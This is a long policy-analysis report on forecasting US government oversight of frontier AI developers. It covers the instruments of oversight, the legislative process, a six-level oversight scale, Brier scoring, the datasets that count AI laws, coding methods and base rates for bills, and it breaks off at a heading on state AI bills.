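# Forecasting government oversight of frontier AI: indicators, base rates and the record of past predictions

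## What counts as government oversight of frontier AI, and what a forecast of it is

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Government oversight of frontier AI is government action that lets officials see, test, restrict or punish what those developers do. President Biden imposed testing and reporting duties on developers by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. Seventeen months later, Trump's Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Throughout this period, forecasters have estimated the probability of various government actions.

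Subsidies, government purchases of AI and restrictions on the sale of AI chips affect the same companies, but the definition counts them as oversight only if they give officials some control over what developers do with their models.

"Frontier" has competing legal meanings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a computation threshold. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model is general in its output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The federal government uses capability under an executive order of June 2026. Agencies run a classified benchmark of a model's hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models count as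 "covered frontier models". A small model that is very good at breaking into computers could easily meet the federal definition but not California's. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), writing that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may be needed.

### The instruments

Governments have several ways to act on a developer, and these differ in how far they bind and how long they last.

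The lightest form of oversight is a request. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Gold reports no legal order behind the request, though OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department act against Anthropic.

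A voluntary accord puts such an understanding in writing. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Infosecurity Magazine) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* (PYMNTS) notes that the accord carries no penalties and that companies need not publish what their auditors find. The companies have since agreed to a timetable, which is not legally binding. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31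 January 2027.

An executive order is a written directive from the President. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that it has the force of law only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. An order stays in force after the President who signed it leaves office, but any successor can revoke it with another order, without consulting anybody. In one of Richards's examples, George H. W. Bush imposed a rule about notices on union membership in federal contractors' workplaces in 1992, Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001 and Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress seldom intervenes, because a President who dislikes an old order can revoke it himself and one who likes it can veto a repeal. Congress can, however, write an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, and a President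 can then no longer drop them at will.

An order can also be modest in content. In its June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing (Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, 2026). An order also can't do everything a President might like. When Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws and consider withholding grants, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can’t block states". *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues,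 2026) records his reply among objections from both parties.

Agency action under existing law is faster and can be much harsher. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled both models for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) traces the claimed authority to a 2018 export-control statute and a regulation on military-intelligence uses abroad, and calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. The restrictions were eased within three weeks. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (National Law Review) reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted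 partners, and that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

A state statute takes longer to make and is harder to remove. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from those that do not comply. State statutes are particularly vulnerable to preemption, since a federal law can override state laws on the same subject.

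A federal statute binds developers nationwide, and only a later statute or a court that finds it unconstitutional can undo it. That makes it the most durable of the instruments and the hardest to obtain.

### How a US bill becomes law

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the route bills usually take and notes that many do not follow it.

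A member introduces the bill in the House or the Senate, and the chamber refers it to a committee. Most of the selection happens there, because committees receive far more bills than they can consider and the chair chooses which get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, but the key step is the markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on whether to report the bill to the full chamber.

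Committee approval does not guarantee a bill a floor vote. The House Science Committee approved eleven AI bills in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for frontier developers, was not among them. It was before a different committee, and its sponsor was still hoping for a hearing. In the House, the majority's leaders decide which bills come to the floor. They can use a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, which requires two-thirds of those voting, or a tailored procedure that requires only a simple majority.

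Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. A minority can therefore hold up a bill by threatening to talk indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. To overcome it, at least 16 senators sign a cloture motion, and the Senate votes on the motion two days of session later. If three-fifths agree, usually 60 senators, consideration is limited to 30 more hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. Senators may have to go through this process once to take up the bill and again to finish it, which uses floor time even when enough senators support the bill.

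Both chambers must then pass identical text. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law, except in certain circumstances when Congress has adjourned. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to override the veto, which rarely happens.

Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the November 2026 midterms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January 2027, a party-line Democratic AI bill could therefore pass the House easily but still be four votes short of cloture in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

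A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced. A measure can also pass as part of another bill. Congress regularly puts AI provisions into the annual defence authorization bill, so a forecaster who tracks only the standalone bill may miss its enactment.

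### Six levels of oversight

The scale below ranks government actions by how much control over developers they give officials. It helps compare an accord with a statute, or one year with another. It was made for this report, and no government or forecasting platform uses it.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI-specific action | A bill that clears committee and goes no further |
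| 1 | Voluntary commitments | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| 2 | Required disclosure or incident reporting | California's SB 53 |
| 3 | Required testing or outside audit | The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, had Congress enacted it, with its review by independent verification organizations |
| 4 | Legal power to block or withdraw a model | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, if Congress enacts it, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
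| 5 | That power used | The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of June 2026 |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals in circulation in early December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. They are the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft.

The scale ranks measures by legal compulsion, regardless of their ambition. The accord provides for an outside auditor, which would put it at level 3 if the companies were bound to comply. They are not, so it stays at level 1. The scale excludes informal pressure because such pressure is hard to observe from outside, and scores for it would mostly be guesses. Some readers will find this too strict. According to Mondaq, taking part in the June order's voluntary review may prove close to mandatory in practice, and Conner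 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting framework a de facto licensing system. Both may well be right about how the framework feels to a developer.

Each period needs two numbers, a peak level and a standing level. The peak level is the highest level reached during the period, however briefly. The standing level is the highest level that rests on rules in force at the period's end. For the federal government in June 2026, the peak was 5, but the standing level was much lower because the action rested on an unpublished letter to one company. The standing level counts only powers that a published rule or statute sets out for AI models. This is a judgement call, since someone who accepts the Commerce Department's reading of the export statute could say that a standing power to block models existed all along. Escalation means a rise in either level, and de-escalation means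 a fall in either.

### What makes a forecast usable

"Washington will get serious about AI regulation" is a prediction nobody can ever mark wrong. A usable forecast needs a probability, a deadline, and resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event happened. For example: a 20% probability that by 31 December 2027 a federal statute becomes law that requires developers of frontier models to undergo an outside audit. (The figure is only an illustration.)

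Most of the difficulty is in the criteria. A question has to specify whether a law counts if it passes inside a defence bill, and whether the event happens on enactment or when the duties begin. Hashim and colleagues note that most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so the two readings could give opposite answers for the same deadline. The June 2026 episode is harder to handle because, according to the National Law Review, nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A question asking whether the government would restrict a frontier model by the end of that month, with publication in the Register as the test, would have resolved "no" while two of the most capable models in the world were offline by government order. A forecaster who correctly predicted the order would have lost points because the question was badly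 written.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

The natural starting point for a probability is a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The estimate depends heavily on which reference class the forecaster chooses. For example, bills that a committee has reported succeed more often than bills introduced in Congress as a whole. The forecaster then adjusts the rate up or down for whatever is special about the case at hand.

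Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the forecasted events happen. If she gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events and about ten happen, she is well calibrated at that level. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so a single surprising outcome is weak evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For one forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For several forecasts it is the average of their scores. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

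Suppose one of ten bills becomes law. Ann gives each bill a 10% chance, so her Brier score is 0.01 on each of the nine failures and 0.81 on the success, an average of 0.09. Bob gives every bill 0% and averages 0.10. Carla gives 60% to the bill that passes and 5% to each of the others, and averages about 0.018. Ann hardly beats Bob, even though her probabilities match the overall frequency exactly. Carla does much better than both because she could tell which bill was more likely to pass. New federal laws are rare, and for rare events a low Brier score is weak evidence of skill. It should be compared with the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate on every question, as Ann did.

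### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasting platforms publish questions with written criteria for resolving them, collect probabilities from volunteers and combine them, usually giving more weight to recent answers or to people with good track records. They tend to word their questions the most carefully and to keep a history of how each forecast changed.

On a betting market, traders buy contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Traders have a financial reason to be right, but few may trade on an obscure regulatory question. Prices on distant or very unlikely events can also be inaccurate, because correcting them ties up money for little return.

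Expert panels answer surveys, and the organizers report the median and spread of the answers. This suits questions too far off for a market, but panels meet infrequently and their answers can be out of date within months. Typically, a single writer or publication produces an annual prediction list and may grade it at the end of the year. The better lists give percentages, but many do not, and their writers then grade themselves on criteria they never wrote down.

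Scenario writers describe a connected sequence of events, often in vivid detail and with dates. A scenario can draw attention to a mechanism that no forecasting platform has a question about. But it rarely gives a probability for each step, and every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely while making it more convincing. To score a scenario, people have to break it into separate claims with deadlines, and two people who do this may produce different lists.

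## How to measure whether oversight is tightening

Rising counts of AI laws are poor evidence that governments are tightening control of frontier AI, although people often cite them. Several organizations publish such counts, but most of the laws they include place no duty on a frontier developer, and the totals seldom fall when a government repeals a law. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the harshest federal action so far, would add at most one to any count. A better method is to record the same few facts about each government action and derive the level of oversight from them. The organizations' datasets are still the best place to find those actions.

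### The main datasets

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is probably the most carefully coded dataset. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched it in 2024, and CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool* puts its size at more than 1,000 laws, regulations and standards. The Emerging Technology Observatory released version 1.30.0 of the *AGORA Dataset* in June 2026.

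According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, screeners aim to collect every federal bill, law, regulation and executive order since 2020 that directly addresses AI. They add state and foreign documents only as they come across them. One annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 codes for risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives to comply and fields of use apply. A second annotator then reviews the document, and the two discuss any disagreement. Each record also shows the document's status (proposed, enacted or defunct) and whether it mainly applies to the government itself.

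AGORA leaves out laws of general application, such as securities or civil rights law, because including them would make the archive unmanageable. That is reasonable, but it makes AGORA less useful for measuring oversight, since the archive would presumably exclude the 2018 export-control statute behind the Anthropic letter. The screeners also rely heavily on official compilations such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register, and the letter never appeared in the Register.

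The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tracks a broader range of policies, including strategies and funding programmes as well as laws. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* gives a total of over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international bodies. The OECD has kept the database since 2019, and its own analysts and official contact points in each country submit the entries, according to *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025). Governments have an incentive to list their announcements.

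The policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has three counts, all starting in 2016. The first covers national AI laws in the G20 countries, where the United States leads with 25 up to 2025, followed by South Korea with 17. The second covers American state laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", which rose from fewer than 10 in 2020 to 150 in 2025. The third covers American federal AI regulations, which rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of those 58.

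The number of AI laws depends heavily on the unit of counting. Stanford HAI counts a large law once, however many AI provisions it contains, and finds that Congress passed 25 AI laws in ten years. AGORA's screeners split such a law into separate documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* finds 147 AI documents in laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and 111 of them come from annual defence authorization acts. Both totals are defensible, although AGORA's is nearly six times as large and covers about half the time.

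The usual sources on state bills are the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) and MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. NCSL's figures for 2025 vary. PYMNTS reports that one NCSL staff member told a conference that states had introduced roughly 1,000 AI bills and enacted about 100. Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* reports that another put the number of bills at "over 1,200". By 20 March 2026, NCSL's tracker listed over 800 bills for 2026, in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

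MultiState's series starts in 2023, with fewer than 200 bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives 635 bills and 99 laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 145 laws for 2025. (The firm's year-end review, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, has 144.)

Other groups use different definitions, some of them narrower. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports the count kept by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, keeps its own count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. The totals for the same states in the same year range from 20 to 159.

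| Counter | What it counts | State AI laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen (NYU) | AI laws, excluding 37 on data centres | 159 |
| Stanford HAI | Laws with "artificial intelligence" in the final text | 150 |
| MultiState | AI broadly defined, including self-driving cars, facial recognition and study committees | 144 |
| Transparency Coalition | AI laws, found in 27 states | 73 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills affecting private-sector AI, passed or signed | 20 |

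The counts also differ on the trend. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, from an earlier edition of the AI Index, reports 131 state laws for 2024, while MultiState reports 99. The number of state laws passed per year therefore grew by about 15% in 2025 on Stanford's figures and by about 45% on MultiState's.

### Why counts mislead

Very few "AI laws" concern frontier models. Of the 144 state laws MultiState counted for 2025, 67 deal with deepfakes, 22 restrict only the government's own use of AI, and 27 contain no mandate. The other 28 put duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI, and most of those are narrow. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an earlier version of MultiState's analysis, lists among them a requirement that food delivery apps let customers reach a human. Two of the 144, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are safety laws for frontier developers.

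The number of bills introduced measures attention, but politicians quote it as a measure of regulation. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, cited "1,200" state bills as evidence that the fifty states were each taking a different approach. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied, using MultiState's November figures, that only 136 had become law and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. The totals also count some bills twice. MultiState counts New York's paired House and Senate bills separately when lawmakers introduce them but once when they pass. Twenty-three states also let bills carry over from 2025 into 2026, so one bill may appear in both years' totals.

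The number of bills can rise while the number of laws falls. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 bills in the 2026 sessions, well above any of the 2025 totals. But Brennen finds that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 a year earlier, and that 29 states had enacted at least one, down from 39.

Deregulation usually raises the count of AI rules, because measures that loosen regulation are counted too. Stanford HAI describes in detail seven of the 58 federal regulations it counts for 2025. Two of the seven are orders meant to reduce regulation, one replacing Biden's AI order and the other targeting state AI laws. A third, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, put export controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of certain closed models. It still adds one to the 2025 total, although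 the Trump administration rescinded it that May. MultiState's definition of an AI law also covers Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits what government may restrict. AGORA gives defunct rules their own status, so they can at least be removed before counting.

The number of new laws can fall while oversight tightens. In the same half-year that the national total fell, Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring frontier developers to arrange yearly outside audits, as Brennen reports. The August version of Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as enacted. The act is stricter than any earlier state law for frontier developers. A required outside audit is level 3 on the oversight scale, one level above SB 53.

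### Published indices of strictness

An index is meant to fix this by scoring laws or countries instead of counting. No published index is a good measure of how strictly governments regulate frontier developers, although several have parts worth reusing.

In *AI Regulation Map*, Ria scores 196 countries from 1 to 5 on five dimensions and updates the scores monthly with an automated research pipeline. She is a software engineer in Chile and says she has no policy experience. Her "maturity index" is the average of three dimensions: regulation status, range of policy tools and enforcement. The scores are hard to use for measuring change because a 5 means the current global frontier, set by the two or three most advanced jurisdictions. Ria warns that a country's score can fall in a month when none of its laws changed. If every country tightened at the same pace, the scores would not move. The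 separate enforcement score is still a good idea because it distinguishes rules on paper from routine audits and published penalties.

*AI legislation*, from the consumer technology site Comparitech, ranks 178 countries by a score out of 14, with points for protections such as those against bias and AI's environmental impact. Most EU countries get 12. Denmark gets an extra point, partly for a copyright law that it was still changing. The ranking mostly reflects how many subjects a country's laws touch on.

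Researchers at MIT have scored AGORA's documents from 1 to 3 on 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors, as *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains. The scores measure coverage, so a document scores well if it describes a risk clearly and specifically in several sentences. An order telling agencies to stop regulating a risk could therefore get the same score as one telling them to start.

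Oversight is also hard to compare across countries because governments use the term "AI regulation" for different things. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) gives the example of Britain, which uses it for an approach with no binding requirements, and the European Union, which uses it for a statute with financial penalties.

### Five attributes to record for each action

The first thing to code is **legal force**. Oxera's *AI Policy Map* (2026) sorts OECD entries into legislation, binding regulation, guidance on how to follow a law, and voluntary principles, which is a sensible starting list. The codebook in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has a category for "de facto regulatory tools". The oversight scale excludes informal pressure, so that category belongs in a note beside the code.

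**Who is covered** should state whether frontier developers are included and what threshold brings them in. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, offers the quickest available filter for state bills, using an F to mark those with provisions only for foundation, frontier or general-purpose models.

**Stage reached** means the earliest point in a model's life (training, internal use or release) at which a duty applies. A rule that begins at release doesn't cover a model that a company only uses internally. SB 53 applies earlier, because it requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to MultiState.

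**Sanction** is the penalty for refusing, such as a fine or a blocked release. Coders write "nothing" if there is no penalty, which will often be the case. When the Emerging Technology Observatory analysed Congress's 147 AI documents, it left out incentives for compliance because the documents rarely addressed them.

To show **whether officials have used it**, the entry should name a case and give its date. If there is no case, the entry should give the date of the last check, because "never used" can become false at any time.

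Each entry also needs a start date and an end date. The log then gives the standing level on day t, from the entries that rest on published rules or statutes:

S(t) = max { levelᵢ : startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ }

Unpublished actions also count toward the peak level. Repeals are now subtracted automatically because an entry stops counting on its end date. Under this formula, though, a second law at level 2 leaves S unchanged even if it covers ten more companies, so the log should also include the number of developers covered.

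### Two executive orders, coded

Biden's order of October 2023 and Trump's of June 2026 both deal with the most capable models, and both are instructions to federal agencies.

| Attribute | October 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on developers, through the Defense Production Act | Voluntary for developers |
| Who is covered | Mainly developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of models that the NSA director designates |
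| Stage reached | Training | Shortly before release |
| Sanction | None in the order; the Act has penalties of its own | None |
| Used | Yes, to obtain reports | Unclear |
| Oversight level | 2 | 1 |

Coding the 2023 order starts with section 4.2, the passage that affects developers. The section is binding because it told the Commerce Department to require reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. It set a computing threshold that Commerce could later replace. The stage is training, because the required reports covered training that was under way or planned. As evidence of use, the White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had compelled developers to report.

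Two careful coders could still disagree about its level. Linklaters describes the order as imposing testing and reporting duties, whereas Stanford HAI mentions reporting requirements for advanced models. The section required companies to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One coder may give it a 3 because a company can't report results without running tests. Another may give it a 2 because the section never orders a company to run them. The second reading is closer to the text. Commerce's demands under the order did bind developers, but a third coder might conclude that the order binds no developer, because it is addressed to officials and so seems to fit AGORA's flag for documents that mainly apply to the government.

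The 2026 order is at level 1 because a developer that declines to give the government early access breaks no rule. But a coder who shared Conner's view that the framework is de facto licensing could score it a 4. Outsiders may never get the facts needed to fill in the "used" row, such as whether the White House made its request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 under the order's procedure.

A three-level disagreement about one order would be larger than most real changes from one year to the next. The rule on informal pressure should therefore be written down before coding starts, and two people should then code the same actions without seeing each other's answers. AGORA's second annotator reviews a document that the first has already coded, which catches errors but probably understates how often they would disagree if each worked alone.

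The standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders sort 20 actions into binding and voluntary, each calls 15 of them voluntary, and they agree on 16. Then pₒ is 0.80 and pₑ is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.47. That is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and too low to support fine comparisons between years.

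### Leading and lagging indicators

Rules in force, fines and blocked releases are lagging indicators because they show what oversight already exists. Leading indicators, which might move earlier, include hearings, committee votes, bill text, opinion polls, and the budgets and staff of the agencies that would oversee AI.

There is little published evidence that the leading indicators predict the lagging ones for frontier AI, and the available figures are discouraging. Stanford HAI counts 18 witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Three years after the 2023 jump, Congress had not enacted a safety law for frontier developers. The mix of witnesses may be part of the reason, since industry's share rose from 13% in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37% in the current one, and company witnesses may well be there to argue against bills.

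Bill text has a mixed record as an indicator of oversight, and in Texas and Colorado the early text was broader than the rules that followed. Texas's AI act looked sweeping when introduced, but the legislature removed most of the private-sector duties before passing it. Colorado enacted a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, delayed it in 2025 and scaled it back in 2026.

Failed measures have sometimes been more informative. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, from the same senator, a year later. The US Senate struck a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025, and in December Trump pursued much the same aim by executive order. In each case, the failed attempt showed that someone with influence wanted the measure and would probably try again in another form. Two cases picked with hindsight are weak evidence, but a forecaster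 should keep failed bills on the list for at least a year.

The relevant budget measures are the funding and headcount of the offices that test models or enforce rules. Stanford HAI estimates that the federal government spent about $20 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, but this money is for buying and researching AI, so an increase in it would not show that oversight is tightening.

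A useful leading indicator has to be more common before a success than before a failure. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is multiplied by the prior odds to get the new odds. Suppose, for illustration, that every AI bill that becomes law had a hearing first, and that 60% of the bills that fail had one too. The ratio is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. A hearing would then raise a bill's chance of passing from 5% to about 8%, a much smaller change than press coverage of the hearing might suggest.

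Agency action under existing law is the hardest kind of oversight to predict with these indicators, because it requires no hearing, committee vote or bill. The Commerce Department needed none of these to send its letter to Anthropic.

### When a response counts as incident-driven

A government action counts as an incident-driven response only if it came after the incident was disclosed, cites the incident, and was not already under way. Without these conditions, almost anything a government does after an AI system causes harm can look like a reaction to it.

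The measurement starts at disclosure because officials can't react to an incident they don't know about. If a company told the government before the public, the measurement should start at the earlier date, if anyone can establish it. The citation can be in the text of the action, in a bill's findings or in an official's statement announcing the action. The action must be new because politicians readily cite a recent incident in support of a bill they have wanted for years.

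The coder has to name the incident before applying the tests, because the same law can fail against one incident and pass against another. The Transparency Coalition says that chatbot laws in California, Maine, New York and Utah followed reports of teenage suicides linked to chatbots. In Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025, Utah enacted its law on 25 March, lawsuits over a widely reported suicide renewed scrutiny of companion chatbots on 26 August, and California enacted SB 243 on 13 October. Utah's law fails when measured against the August lawsuits because it came first. California's law came afterwards but also fails, because the bill had been before the legislature since January. The California law could pass all three tests if measured against an earlier death, which became public through a lawsuit in October 2024.

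The test will miss some real effects of incidents, which makes governments look less responsive than they are. An incident may revive a stalled bill or lead legislators to add a tougher clause to one that was going to pass anyway. The fairest treatment is to code the new clause as a separate action if it cites the incident, and to leave out the rest of the bill. The test will also miss an agency that acts because of an incident but never says so, which is quite likely where national security is involved.

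People remember the incidents that led to new rules and forget those that led to nothing, which makes governments seem more responsive than they are. A response rate is meaningful only if researchers first list the incidents, without regard to what governments did, and then allow each one the same period for a response, such as six months from disclosure.

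## How often bills, orders and agency rules take effect

Between January 2017 and January 2025, about one in forty bills introduced in Congress became law. A forecaster who starts from that figure will give almost any AI bill a 2% or 3% chance, and will usually be right. The figure is much too low for most forecasts of AI oversight, which are about whether Congress will pass something on a subject, by any route, before a given date.

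### From introduction to enactment in Congress

| Congress | Bills and joint resolutions introduced | Public laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | 11,416 | 442 | 3.9% |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 14,342 | 344 | 2.4% |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 15,234 | 362 | 2.4% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 16,554 | 274 | 1.7% |

The figures up to 2022 come from Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). For the 118th Congress, the figures for introductions come from the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026), and those for laws come from the National Archives' *118th Congress*.

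The share fell partly because members introduced more bills, which takes almost no effort. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) notes that Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills on a single day in March 2023, and none went any further. Many of the bills that are enacted face no opposition. In 2023, for example, Congress passed laws to name two veterans' clinics and another to mint coins for the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary. A bill that imposes obligations on some of the world's richest companies is probably less likely to become law than the average bill.

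Most bills stall in committee. In the 118th Congress, committees reported about 1,400 bills and joint resolutions to their own chambers, or 8.5% of those introduced. That Congress enacted 274 laws, so at most about 20% of reported bills became law in their own right. The true share is lower because some laws skipped the committee stage, such as the 2023 law declassifying information on the origin of COVID-19, which the Senate passed on the day it was introduced.

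*Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) reports similar figures for the three Congresses before that. Between 21% and 29% of the Senate bills that got past committee became law on their own. In each of the three Congresses, only 28% of the House bills that reached the Senate became stand-alone laws, and more than half received no action there.

AI bills show the same gap between stages. None of the eleven that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena reported in Broadband Breakfast. The bills were not particularly contentious. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act among those the committee reported favourably. If each bill had a 20% chance of becoming law, about two of the eleven would.

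The lack of floor votes by mid-September is only weak evidence against them, because Congress passes most of its laws late in its two-year term. In the 118th Congress, 240 of the 274 laws came in the second year. Legis1 counts 101 laws in the first 534 days of the current Congress, through June 2026, and suggests that this Congress may overtake the last one. It says earlier Congresses nearly doubled their totals from that point, but doubling 101 would give only about 200, so this Congress would need an unusually busy finish to exceed 274.

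Presidential vetoes stop very few bills. Presidents vetoed 23 measures in these four Congresses, and Congress overrode one veto. All nine vetoes in 2023 were of resolutions disapproving actions by a federal agency or the District of Columbia. A President's opposition still matters a great deal, but mostly earlier, when party leaders decide which bills get floor time.

### Bills that pass inside other bills

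The enactment rates above don't count bills whose text becomes law inside another bill. Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call these bills hitchhikers. They searched for them by comparing the text of failed bills with laws, using software that works like plagiarism detection. In LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, the three researchers report that about half of all bills that become law do so as hitchhikers. Their count leaves out bills that were enacted only in part or revived in a later Congress.

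*Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, examines thirty years of laws and finds that more bills now pass inside other measures than on their own. Among Senate bills that got past committee, the number that passed this way rose from 36 in the 115th Congress to 102 in the 117th. Counting them along with stand-alone laws raises the success rate for such bills in the 117th from 29% to 47%. Representative Don Bacon introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress. None became law under its own number, but 11 became law in substance inside other bills.

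Doubling the stand-alone rate from about 2.5% to about 5% is therefore a reasonable rough correction for an average bill. It may be too small for AI bills, since three-quarters of the AI documents that AGORA found in enacted federal laws came from annual defence authorization acts.

The correction applies less clearly to rules for frontier developers. The LegBranch paper suggests that hitchhikers do well partly because few people notice them, so they are more likely to be judged on their merits. People would notice a licensing or audit requirement for OpenAI and Google. In 2025, the Senate removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws even though it was part of a budget bill.

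A forecaster also has to track a bill's text rather than its number. The Affordable Care Act, a 900-page health insurance law, passed under the number of a seven-page bill about mortgage help for service personnel.

### State AI bills

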